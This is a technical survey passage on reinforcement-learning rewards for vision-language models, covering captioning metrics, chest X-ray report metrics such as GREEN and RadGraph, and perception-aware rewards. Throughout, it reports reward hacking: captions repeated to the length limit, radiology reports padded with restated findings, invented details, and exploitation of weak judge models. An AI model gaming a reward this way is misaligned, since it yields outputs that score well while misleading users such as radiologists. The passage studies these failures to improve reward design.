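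The weight is the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose captions contain the sequence. If "street" appears in the captions of one image in ten and "firetruck" in those of one in 200, their weights are 2.3 and 5.3. The formula multiplies the weights from both captions, so a shared "firetruck" adds about five times as much to the numerator as a shared "street". The word "a" adds almost nothing because it appears in the captions of almost every image. A correct synonym or detail adds nothing if no annotator used it.

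SPICE compares content instead of wording. A parser turns each caption into a set of statements about objects, attributes and relations, and the score is the F1 between the two sets. "A blonde woman in a red coat crosses the street" gives seven statements: a woman, a coat, a street, the woman is blonde, the coat is red, the woman is in the coat, and she crosses the street. "A woman walking down a street while holding an umbrella" gives five, and only the woman and the street match. The F1 is therefore 2 × 2/(5 + 7), or 0.33.

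### Training on each caption metric

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, made this kind of training practical. They used REINFORCE and weighted each sampled caption by its reward minus the reward of the caption the model would produce in ordinary use, so a sampled caption becomes more likely only if it scores higher than this default. They trained the same captioning model on four metrics in turn. Three of these were BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words; ROUGE-L, which measures the longest shared sequence of words, allowing gaps; and METEOR, which matches single words, including synonyms.

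| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| Reward: CIDEr | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| Reward: BLEU | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| Reward: ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| Reward: METEOR | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

Training on each metric produced the best score on that metric. Training on CIDEr also raised all the others substantially, and combinations of metrics did no better overall. Training on METEOR lowered the other three metrics and scored only 0.4 points higher on METEOR than training on CIDEr did.

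All four metrics measure overlap with the same human captions, so a rise in all four is weak evidence that the generated captions improved. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, point out that the winners of COCO's 2015 captioning challenge outscored human captions on these metrics, although people wrote much better captions. SPICE, the exception, correlated strongly with human ratings and ranked human captions above those of the competing systems.

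They therefore trained a model on SPICE, and it produced long, ungrammatical, repetitive captions. Its caption for a photograph of a fire engine described a red double-decker bus and continued "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus" until it reached the 30-word limit.

This is unsurprising given how SPICE is calculated. It compares sets, so repeating a statement doesn't lower the score. Adding a new statement raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of matching exceeds half the current score. For the woman with the umbrella, that threshold is 17%, so the model can raise its expected score by adding any object that is moderately likely to be in the scene. Grammar doesn't affect the score as long as the parser can read the sentence.

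Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out that a metric used for testing should give high scores to good captions, but one used for training must also avoid giving high scores to bad ones, because the policy will learn to produce any bad captions that score well. This applies to every reward in this field. SPICE meets the first condition but not the second. Its correlation with human ratings was measured on captions written by people and ordinary models, and almost none of those repeated the same object until they reached the length limit.

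To fix this, they summed SPICE and CIDEr with equal weight and called the result SPIDEr. CIDEr rewards the word order of fluent captions, which limits the repetition. They compared SPIDEr with a weighted mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, and asked three people to rate each caption for 492 test images. The model trained on the mix scored higher on all seven of COCO's standard measures, but raters considered more of the SPIDEr model's captions at least "okay", a statistically significant difference of 4 percentage points. Both models did better than one trained by imitation alone, which reached 38%. In a separate check, raters accepted 87% of human captions, so all the models were still far behind.

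### Better captions from the same image features

Pinto and colleagues included captioning in their 2023 experiments, with CIDEr as the reward. Reward training raised CIDEr from 120.0 to 134.5 with a base-size vision encoder and from 121.7 to 138.7 with a large one. With the base-size encoder, that gain was about eight times the 1.7 points gained by switching to the large encoder without reward training.

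Reward training seems mainly to have made high-scoring captions the model's usual output, so the rise in score doesn't show that the model's sight improved by that much. Pinto and colleagues sampled many captions per image from the model before reward training. Pools of more than 100 captions contained some with very high CIDEr scores, but the model could not pick them out. Even its most probable caption from 10,000 samples scored much lower than the reward-trained model's output. After reward training, more than half of the model's samples scored above 125, compared with fewer than 5% before.

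A caption can score highly on CIDEr because it describes the image accurately or because its wording happens to match the annotators'. Selecting the best of 100 captions by CIDEr favours both, so even for the good captions in the pool, the reason for a high score is ambiguous.

The earlier experiments by Rennie and colleagues separate perception from wording more cleanly. They did not train the image network, so the language model received the same image features before and after reward training. The entire 15-point rise in CIDEr therefore came from how the model turned those features into words, which can include using them better. For a photograph of a blue boat beside a building, one set of models described a blue umbrella before reward training and a blue boat afterwards. A weaker set, which compressed the image into a single vector, failed both times. One picture is weak evidence, but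 it suggests that a reward can help a model use visual information it already has and cannot supply information that the encoder discarded.

Pinto and colleagues trained the encoder at a tenth of the learning rate, so their gain may include some improvement in vision, though CIDEr alone can't show how much.

### Grading chest X-ray reports

In radiology, the wording of a report matters less than whether its findings are correct. "No pleural effusion" and "small pleural effusion" share most of their words, but only the second means there is fluid around the lungs. Researchers have therefore built metrics that extract clinical content from a report and compare it with what a radiologist wrote.

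RadGraph F1 compares the entities in a generated report with those in the reference report. An entity is either a part of the body, such as "lung", or an observation, such as "effusion". A language model extracts the entities from both reports, and the metric is the F1 between the two lists. The model was trained on 500 reports in which radiologists marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations, according to *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022), which introduced the metric as a reward.

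*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) averages the metric's three versions into one reward. The simple version matches an entity's text and label. The partial version also checks whether the entity has relations to others, and the complete version checks the type and target of each relation. If the radiologist wrote "small effusion, left lung" and the model wrote "effusion, right lung", two of the model's three entities match two of the four in the reference, so the simple score is 4/7, or 0.57. Naming the wrong side could lead a doctor to put a needle into the healthy half of the chest, but it lowers the score no more than any other mismatched word.

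GREEN uses a judge model instead. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model of about 7 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of reports that GPT-4 had annotated. It counts the findings on which two reports agree and sorts the errors into six types: false findings, missed findings, wrong location, wrong severity, and two kinds of mistake about comparisons with earlier scans. The score is

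$$\mathrm{GREEN}=\frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings}+\text{clinically significant errors}},$$

or 0 if nothing matches. Three matched findings and two significant errors give 0.6. Ostmeier and colleagues tested the metric on 200 pairs of reports in which six radiologists had counted errors. GREEN's correlation with their counts was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for RadGraph F1, and the radiologists' correlations with one another ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. As a test, then, GREEN was about as consistent with a radiologist as another radiologist would be.

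Both metrics compare the model's text with one radiologist's text without using the X-ray, so a policy can also increase its reward by learning which findings reports usually mention.

### GREEN scores and radiologists' preferences

In *Preference Fine-Tuning for Factuality in Chest X-Ray Interpretation Models Without Human Feedback*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GREEN to train a report generator and then asked radiologists about the results. They started with CheXagent, a chest X-ray model with 8 billion parameters, sampled four reports for each of about 80,000 training examples, and used GREEN to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the model on these pairs with five methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The best known of these, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better report relative to the worse one.

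Four radiologists compared the new reports with CheXagent's original ones for 60 test examples. The win rates below have standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points.

| Method | GREEN | Average words | Radiologists preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.249 | 63 | – |
| DPO | 0.354 | 158 | 17% |
| IPO | 0.349 | 113 | 23% |
| KTO | 0.340 | 78 | 55% |
| ORPO | 0.322 | 69 | 62% |
| SimPO | 0.315 | 64 | 48% |

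The two methods with the highest GREEN scores did worst with the radiologists. DPO made reports 2.5 times as long, mostly by repeating words or whole sentences. The training pairs barely favoured longer reports, with preferred reports averaging 56 words and rejected ones 53. In one example, DPO and SimPO both reached a perfect GREEN score of 1, even though the DPO report was far longer and ended mid-sentence.

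Repetition may raise the GREEN score because the judge model sometimes counts a restated finding as another match. The published error counts are consistent with this. Before training, reports averaged 4.9 significant errors and a GREEN score of 0.249, which implies about 1.6 matched findings. After DPO, they averaged 4.2 errors and a score of 0.354, which implies about 2.3 matches. But missed findings did not decrease (2.40 before, 2.43 after). Matched and missed findings should add up to the number of findings in the radiologist's report, which training can't change, yet the sum rises from 4.0 to 4.7. For ORPO, which repeats little, it is 4.2. These figures are rough because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages.

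Radiologists preferred ORPO's reports to the originals overall, and the reason they gave most often was that the reports contained less false information. Checking other automatic metrics would also have revealed the problem. KTO and ORPO, the only methods with win rates above one half, were also the only ones that improved all six automatic metrics on both test datasets. DPO raised GREEN by 42% but lowered two general measures of text similarity. With only five methods, the match between win rates and metrics could be a coincidence, but it supports checking a reward against metrics not used in training.

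### Report generators trained since 2025

Later projects have moved from preference pairs to GRPO, and most combine several metrics. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) shows why one metric may not be enough. With RadGraph F1 alone as the reward, no other metric improved and the reports became very short. An F1 over entities, like SPICE, rewards adding any finding with a fair chance of matching, so the short reports are surprising. They may be short because only entities count, which lets the policy cut everything that connects them.

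Their main reward was RadCliQ, which combines RadGraph F1, a general measure of text similarity, and a comparison of the conditions that CheXbert, an automatic labeller, finds in each report. They applied it to both the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B and RadVLM, the same model after SFT on more than a million radiology examples. Lower RadCliQ scores are better, and the last column weights rare and common conditions equally.

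| Model | RadCliQ | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 1.67 | 10.8 | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-VL with GRPO | 1.05 | 22.5 | 25.8 | 22.3 |
| RadVLM | 1.14 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
| RadVLM with GRPO | 0.86 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 33.4 |

GREEN was not part of the reward, so its rise in both models is a good sign. In the middle rows, the general model with GRPO scored higher on the reward than the model with radiology training, but it was clearly worse on GREEN and on rare conditions. It had apparently learned to write reports that resemble the references without learning to recognise many of the less common diseases. However, Gundersen and colleagues warn that GREEN favours long answers, which may have inflated its scores for some of the other rewards they tried.

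Projects differ in which metrics they combine. *EditGRPO* (2025) sums RadGraph F1, CheXbert F1 and a third clinical score with equal weight. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compares a purely clinical reward with two ways of adding BLEU. The clinical reward alone gave a clinical F1 of 0.514 but a BLEU-4 of only 0.046. Mixing in BLEU from the start gave 0.510 and 0.081. Adding it only in a second phase gave 0.516 and 0.097, roughly doubling BLEU-4 with no visible loss in clinical F1. The paper describes mixing in BLEU from the start as forcing a sacrifice of accuracy for style, but a drop of 0.004 in clinical F1 is too small to support that without repeated runs.

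Other teams have reported no such conflict. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, rewarded only BLEU-4, a measure of wording, because it varied little and tended to rise with the clinical metrics. Their model reached a RadGraph F1 of 0.246, 12.8% above the best earlier system in their comparison. They selected checkpoints using a broader validation score that combined measures of wording with RadGraph F1. At fixed intervals, training returned to the best-scoring checkpoint and made it the new reference for the KL penalty, which allows the policy to move further from its starting point than a fixed reference would. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RadGraph F1 rose from 16.9 after SFT to 27.9 after GRPO, and BLEU-2 also rose slightly.

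All of these gains are on automatic metrics. The reports that the radiologists in Hein and colleagues' study rejected had also improved on RadGraph F1, from 0.215 to 0.247, so a higher score on such a metric does not show that a radiologist would prefer the report.

### Captions graded by question answering

A newer kind of caption reward needs no reference caption. *CapRL* (2025) gives the policy's caption to a language model that cannot see the image and asks it multiple-choice questions about the image. The reward is the share of questions it answers correctly. If a caption mentions a red frisbee, an example from the follow-up *CapRL++* (2026), the language model can answer a question about the frisbee's colour, but if the caption says only that people are playing in a park, the model has to guess.

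This removes the incentive to copy annotators' phrasing. "Crimson" works as well as "red", a detail that no annotator mentioned can earn credit, and repeating a sentence doesn't help the language model answer more questions. Grading is also simple because a program only has to check which option the language model chose. The caption is the final product here, while other methods reward a description for helping the policy itself reach an answer.

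The new weakness is that an error can lower the reward only if a question concerns it. Suppose a caption supports correct answers to eight of ten questions. Adding a nonexistent dog, a wrong brand name and an imaginary sunset leaves the reward at 0.8 unless a question concerns one of them. Even when a question does, guessing often raises the expected reward. With four options, a language model that finds nothing relevant in the caption is right about 25% of the time, so the policy gains on average by stating any detail that is more than 25% likely to be true. A reader who relies on the caption would want much better odds. The reward therefore favours long, confident captions, much as SPICE did, although these can be fluent.

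The questions also limit what the policy can learn. *CapRL* used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to write both the questions and the answers. If that model misreads a number on a chart, a caption with the correct number loses reward, and if it regularly makes the same mistake, the policy can learn to make it too. *CapRL++* extends the method to video. Even a short clip contains far more detail than a list of questions can cover, so there is more room for captions to include invented details that no question tests.

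## Why rewarding only the final answer trains perception weakly

In captioning and box-drawing tasks, the model's description of the image is the final output. Most reinforcement learning on VLMs instead uses questions about mathematics, science or charts, where reading the image is only the first step. The usual reward for these questions is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. A program can check the answer against a key with little computation, but the result doesn't identify which step went wrong.

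### One reward for seeing and reasoning

Suppose a figure shows a right-angled triangle whose short sides are labelled 6 and 8. The question asks for the longest side and offers four options, of which 10 is correct. The policy samples four answers:

| Labels it reads | What it does next | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | Applies Pythagoras | 10 | 1 | +1 |
| 6 and 8 | Adds the two sides | 14 | 0 | −1 |
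| 6 and 3 | Finds no matching option and guesses | 10 | 1 | +1 |
| 6 and 3 | Finds no matching option and guesses | 12 | 0 | −1 |

All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so the update discourages the correct reading before the faulty addition and encourages the misreading before the lucky guess. In this group the two effects cancel, so the policy learns nothing about reading labels. Researchers call this a credit assignment problem.

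Both errors occur in practice. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which shares only its name with Yu and colleagues' project, shows a geometry problem in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B refers to a triangle that isn't in the figure but still guesses the right answer. After training with an outcome reward, the model refers to a line that doesn't exist. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case, in which a model read a figure correctly but reasoned badly, and after GRPO it misread the figure as well.

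On average, an outcome reward still favours correct reading. Let $s$ be the chance of a right answer after a correct reading and $g$ the chance after a wrong one. Reading correctly then raises the expected reward by $s-g$. If the policy solves 90% of the problems it reads correctly and none of those it misreads, the difference is 0.9. If it solves 30% of the problems it reads correctly and guesses right on 25% of those it misreads, the difference is only 0.05, which is easily lost in the noise of a small group of sampled responses. An outcome reward should therefore train perception best when the reasoning is easy and guessing rarely works.

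### The errors that remain after training

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B using GRPO with an outcome reward, then examined by hand 200 of its wrong answers from four benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic. They classed 67% as perception errors, such as attaching the label x to the wrong side of a figure. The rest were faulty reasoning, arithmetic mistakes and final answers that contradicted the model's own working. This finding led them to develop PAPO, a training objective that encourages the model to rely on the image.

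Xiao and colleagues found similar shares in two 7B models after the same kind of training, with perception errors causing 68% to 78% of the failures they examined. These counts show what limits a trained model but not what the training changed. If reinforcement learning removed half the perception errors and three quarters of the reasoning errors, perception would account for a larger share of the remaining errors even though it had much improved.

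Comparing each model with its untrained version is more informative. Xiao and colleagues checked perception on 50 problems before and after training and found no significant difference for either model. However, each model's perception changed on only six problems, so their test could have reached significance only if all six changes went in the same direction. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, made a similar comparison on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems. They found that GRPO substantially reduced reasoning errors but hardly changed the number of perception errors.

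### Puzzles that separate reading from solving

Classifying errors by hand depends on someone's judgement of where a solution first went wrong. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* by using two puzzles whose content a program can write out exactly in text. In graph colouring, the image shows seven to nine dots, some joined by lines, and the model must colour the dots with as few colours as possible, giving joined dots different colours. The exact text is the list of lines. In Sudoku, the image shows a partly filled grid with handwritten digits, and the exact text is that grid.

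The researchers trained two models with about 2 billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, to copy the puzzle out as text before solving it. They then measured three accuracies on 500 test puzzles. Perception accuracy is the share of puzzles where the model's copy matches the correct text exactly, so one wrong digit fails a whole Sudoku grid. End-to-end accuracy is the share of puzzles the model solves from the image. Reasoning accuracy is the share it solves when the researchers replace its copy with the correct text and let it continue from there.

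That replacement is necessary because a model's own copy can make the puzzle easier. A model that overlooks half the lines in a graph has fewer constraints to satisfy, and one that overlooks all of them needs only a single colour. If the researchers had checked each solution against the model's own copy, a model that misread the graph could have been scored as reasoning well.

Both kinds of post-training improved reasoning more than perception, for both models and both puzzles. The difference was largest in SFT, which started from models that scored near zero on both measures. On Sudoku, SFT raised reasoning accuracy by 43.6 points for Qwen3-VL and 44.8 for InternVL3.5, but perception by only 9.8 and 0.2.

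### Too few tokens or too weak a reward

Wu and colleagues tested two explanations. One is that perception takes up too few tokens to influence training much. Copying a puzzle takes far fewer tokens than solving it, which can involve long stretches of trial and correction, and both SFT and GRPO average over tokens. In the SFT data, perception accounted for 2.2% of the tokens in graph colouring and 2.5% in Sudoku. For Qwen3-VL on graph colouring, it contributed 1.3% of the loss.

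To test this, they averaged the loss separately over perception tokens and reasoning tokens, then combined the two with adjustable weights. In SFT, giving perception more weight improved perception but made reasoning somewhat worse. The best fixed weight raised end-to-end accuracy by 10.0 to 13.8 points over standard SFT. A method that adjusts the weights automatically during training did as well or better, with gains of up to 18.2 points.

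The same change made reinforcement learning worse. For Qwen3-VL on graph colouring, perception accuracy was 22.6% with standard GRPO, 15.4% when perception tokens received a tenth of the total weight, and 2.2% when they received half. This makes sense if the advantages poorly reflect whether the model perceived the image correctly. When perception tokens make up 2.2% of an answer, giving them half the weight multiplies their advantages by about 23, including those that reward misreadings. Updates that large may also destabilise training by themselves, but perception accuracy fell even at the smaller weight, which multiplies the advantages by less than five.

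The other explanation is that the outcome reward is too weakly correlated with correct perception. Across 2,500 sampled answers per setting, the reward's correlation was 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning and only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception. Cho and colleagues report a similar correlation for geometry problems, 0.43 between the share of answers that a judge model considered perceptually sound and the share that received a positive advantage. But they calculated this correlation across different problems, while GRPO compares answers to the same problem.

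The contrast in Wu and colleagues' correlations is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each sampled answer continues from the model's own copy of the puzzle, so they had to use a reasoning measure here that they otherwise avoided. In Sudoku, a misread digit often leaves a grid with no solution, so a perception error can also count as a reasoning error. Changing the reward and testing whether perception improves gives better evidence.

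### Mixing perception and answer rewards

Wu and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with

$$R=\alpha\,a_p+(1-\alpha)\,a,$$

where $a_p$ is 1 if the copied puzzle is exactly right, $a$ is 1 if the final solution is right, and both are otherwise 0. Suppose the policy samples four answers to a Sudoku. One copies and solves the grid correctly, one copies it correctly but makes a mistake in solving it, and two copy it wrongly and fail. With $\alpha=0.5$, their rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

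| Sampled answer | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid right, solution right | +1.73 | +1.51 | +1 |
| Grid right, solution wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 | +1 |
| Grid wrong, solution wrong (two answers) | −0.58 | −0.90 | −1 |

At $\alpha=0$, the correct copy followed by a wrong solution is penalised as heavily as the two wrong copies. At $\alpha=1$, the wrong solution is reinforced as strongly as the right one, so training does not favour solving the puzzle correctly. At $\alpha=0.5$, the right solution ranks first, the correct copy with a wrong solution second, and the wrong copies last. The mixed reward also helps when every solution in a group is wrong, because a correct copy still earns 0.5.

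The best $\alpha$ usually lies between the extremes because solving a puzzle from an image takes both perception and reasoning, and a fixed amount of training has to improve both. Suppose training could produce a model that reads 20% of puzzles correctly and solves 60% of those, one that reads 60% and solves 20% of those, or one that manages 45% on each. The first two models would solve 12% of puzzles from the image, and the third about 20%. In the experiments, larger values of $\alpha$ improved perception and weakened reasoning, though the pattern was noisy. The table gives end-to-end accuracy, with the best non-zero $\alpha$ in the last column.

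| Model and puzzle | Before reinforcement learning | Answer reward | Best mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, graph colouring | 10.2 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5, graph colouring | 15.8 | 20.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, Sudoku | 18.4 | 50.6 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3.5, Sudoku | 14.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The mixed reward raised accuracy by as much as 6.0 points but lowered it by 1.6 in one of the four settings. Most figures come from single runs, and with 500 test puzzles the sampling error is about two points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Picking the best of several values of $\alpha$ also inflates the results in the last column. When the researchers repeated a Sudoku run five times at $\alpha=0.8$, apparently using Qwen3-VL, accuracy averaged 54.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. That suggests a gain of around four points rather than six.

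These gains also rely on exact perception labels, which exist only because a program drew the puzzles. When a stronger model's reading of the image replaced these labels, Qwen3-VL's gain on graph colouring fell from 3.6 points to 2.2. Photographs and textbook diagrams have no complete text description to check the policy's description against, so for real tasks Wu and colleagues had a judge model decide whether the policy's description was accurate and sufficient. With $\alpha=0.5$, accuracy rose by 1.3 points on MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) and 0.9 on MMMU-Pro (university subjects), and stayed the same on HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and invented details.

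Mixing rewards solves only part of the credit problem. At $\alpha=0.5$ in the Sudoku example, faulty reasoning after a correct copy still receives the whole response's positive advantage. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, had a 7B model mark which parts of its response described the image and which parts reasoned about it. When the final answer was wrong, they reduced the penalty for descriptions that passed a separate check and increased it for those that failed.

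| Training | V* | HRBench | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | 79.7 | 70.1 | 55.3 | 74.4 |
| Answer and perception rewards, added | 83.1 | 72.5 | 54.6 | 74.1 |
| The same, with separate penalties | 86.6 | 74.2 | 54.8 | 73.8 |

V* and HRBench test whether a model can find fine details in large images, and scores on both improved at each step. Accuracy on MMMU and MathVista, which demand more reasoning, barely changed. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues saw only small gains on real tasks, since two of their three benchmarks also demand more reasoning. Even separate penalties don't ensure that the policy uses the visual information it extracts. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) points out that a perception reward doesn't constrain the link between description and reasoning, so a policy can describe a figure correctly and then reason without using that description.

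### When the answer reward is enough

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, looked for the same imbalance on ordinary benchmarks. For each question a model got wrong, they checked whether it could answer correctly when given a stronger model's description of the image. Reinforcement learning brought smaller gains on benchmarks where these descriptions corrected more of the untrained model's errors. Giving more weight to a perception reward did not reliably help more on those benchmarks. The measure tends to overcount perception errors, because each error had up to four chances to be corrected and a good description can also spare the model some reasoning.

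But the imbalance depends on the questions, as Ye, Jiang and colleagues show in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026). They trained a 3B model on geometry problems with every image replaced by a plain grey rectangle. When tested with real images, it had gained 12.5 percentage points, about half the 23.8 points it gained when trained with the images. For a 7B model, the share was nearly four fifths. Much of the benefit of ordinary training therefore didn't come from learning to see. Training with the images also barely changed the 3B model's ability to locate a named point in a plot.

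They then wrote questions that a model can't answer without finding something in the image, such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The reward depended only on the answer's correctness and format. On plots with 20 points, more crowded than any in training, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a shorter comparison, training with grey images produced almost none of the gain.

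The difference $s-g$ predicts this. Without the image, the untrained model answered only 0.3% of these questions correctly, and once it has found the right point, it only has to read off a number. The answer is therefore right almost exactly when the perception is right, so rewarding the answer also rewards perception. When Ye and colleagues added a caption that gave away the answer, keeping the images and reward the same, the gain fell by nearly two thirds.

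## Rewards for describing the image correctly

Geometry problems, unlike Ye and colleagues' plots, still require a good deal of reasoning after the model has read the figure. Several groups therefore have the policy describe the image before or while it reasons, and reward the description separately. The main difficulty, as with captions, is checking free text.

### Comparing the solution with reference facts

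Xiao and colleagues, who found that rewarding correct answers left perception almost unchanged, compare the policy's solution with a list of facts about the figure. To make the lists, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve problems from Geometry3K, a collection of geometry exercises, and kept 1,442 solutions with correct answers. A text-only model then extracted short statements from each solution, such as "GE = 10". A manual check of 100 examples found minor errors in four.

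During training, a judge model (the text-only Qwen2.5-32B) reads the policy's solution and decides whether it reflects each fact. The judge doesn't receive the image. With $o_j=1$ if the solution reflects fact $j$ and 0 otherwise, the perception reward is

$$r_v=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}o_j.$$

A solution that reflects four of five facts earns a perception reward of 0.8. The total reward adds this, weighted by 0.7, to the rewards for the answer and the format. It also includes a repetition penalty, because the perception reward made the policy repeat itself.

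For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average over eight benchmarks was 47.4 before training, 50.6 after GRPO with an answer reward and 53.0 with the full method. With the repetition penalty but not the perception reward, the average was 51.7, so the perception reward accounts for a little over half of the 2.4-point gain over GRPO. More direct evidence comes from 50 problems that the researchers checked by hand. The full method corrected the model's perception on ten and spoiled it on two, while the answer reward alone corrected it on four and spoiled it on two.

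The weight of the perception reward hardly mattered. Values from 0.1 to 0.9 all gave averages between 52.5 and 53.0, probably because of how GRPO scales rewards. When every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, only the perception reward $v_i$ may differ, and its weight $\gamma$ cancels:

$$A_i=\frac{\gamma v_i-\gamma\bar v}{\gamma s_v}=\frac{v_i-\bar v}{s_v},$$

where $\bar v$ and $s_v$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Even a lightly weighted perception reward then determines the whole update. This is useful on questions where the answer reward teaches nothing, but it also gives the judge's mistakes full force there.

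As with CapRL, the reward doesn't penalise invented details as long as the solution also contains the right ones. Some of the reference facts don't require looking at the figure. In a sample of 99 statements from Geometry3K, eight were already in the question's text and ten required some reasoning. In another geometry dataset, only a quarter of the statements were purely visual, so Xiao and colleagues didn't use it.

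A weak judge did more damage than random errors. When a 7B model replaced the 32B judge, the perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early, but the trained model scored below the untrained one on MathVerse (46.1 compared with 47.4) and MathVision, a set of competition problems (24.2 compared with 25.1). Randomly reversing 20% of the 32B judge's decisions gave an average score of 51.5. Xiao and colleagues consider this robust because it is still above plain GRPO, but it is no better than the 51.7 they obtained without any perception reward. The random errors seem to have cancelled the benefit, whereas the weak judge made consistent errors that the policy could exploit.

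In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed the reference facts. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was given the image and the policy's response, and scored their agreement from 0 to 1. This reward rose rapidly and saturated at about 100 steps. From then on, answer accuracy in training stayed below that of the run with reference facts. The final model averaged 51.0 on the benchmarks, barely above plain GRPO. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, though the training curves don't show how the policy raised its score. It may have made fewer or vaguer claims. For example, "The figure shows a circle and several lines" can agree fully with the image, but it doesn't help in finding a length and would earn no credit against a list of reference facts.

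### Similarity scores and keywords

In those experiments, judging took 47.5 of the 154 seconds in each training step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Before Reasoning*, used scores that were faster to compute and trained perception and reasoning in separate stages. They first used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to begin each response with an image description. The first reinforcement-learning stage then scored the description regardless of whether the final answer was right, and the second stage rewarded correct answers.

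The description receives two scores. One comes from FG-CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and compares them. If $s$ is the similarity between the image and the description, the reward is $\min(1, s/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. The other score is the share of reference keywords that appear in the description. A stronger VLM, Seed1.5-VL, supplied the keywords, and people checked them.

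For the perception stage, the researchers chose 36,000 questions that the policy had answered correctly in all eight attempts. A perception reward can still provide a training signal on such questions, even though an answer reward cannot. However, the policy had little left to learn from them. Its average keyword reward was already about 0.86 at the start and rose to 0.93.

| Training | MathVista |
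|---|---|
| None | 68.2 |
| SFT | 69.8 |
| SFT, then perception stage | 71.4 |
| SFT, then reasoning stage | 74.3 |
| SFT, then both stages | 76.0 |

The perception stage added 1.6 or 1.7 points on MathVista, depending on whether the reasoning stage followed. The gain is plausible but not certain, because MathVista has only 1,000 questions and each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. In a separate comparison on the same training data, rewarding perception and answers together scored 72.7, while rewarding answers alone scored 73.9. Wu and colleagues usually got better results with a mixed reward, but they could check each copied puzzle exactly, and similarity and keywords are much looser measures.

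The easiest way for the policy to raise these scores was to write more, and Chen and colleagues report that it drifted into loops and redundant text. After the perception stage, the average length was 486 without a length penalty and 359 with one. Without the penalty, MathVista accuracy was 69.1, down from 69.8 before the stage. Even with a length penalty, the keyword reward can miss errors. If the keywords are single labels and numbers, "AB is 6 and BC is 8" earns the same keyword reward as "AB is 8 and BC is 6".

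### A judge model that checks the description against the image

A strong VLM can notice swapped labels. *More Than the Final Answer* (Just, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents PeRL-VL, a method in which GPT-4o checks the policy's description. GPT-4o scores the description 1 if it is both faithful to the image and sufficient for solving the problem, and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared three ways to combine this score with the answer reward. The table omits a further 0.1 for correct formatting.

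| Answer | Description | Answer reward only | Sum | Soft gate | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right | Rejected | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hard gate gives no reward for a lucky guess after the model misreads the image. It also gives none when the model describes the image correctly but then makes a reasoning error, whereas the sum still rewards the correct description. The three versions performed almost equally, averaging 66.6 for the sum, 66.9 for the soft gate and 67.2 for the hard gate.

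The paper's abstract reports a rise from 63.3% to 68.8% on average for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the untrained model's five benchmark scores average 62.6%. Only part of the rise comes from rewarding perception:

| Training | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 64.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer and description (hard gate) | 67.2 |
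| Full method, with SFT on text-only reasoning first | 68.8 |

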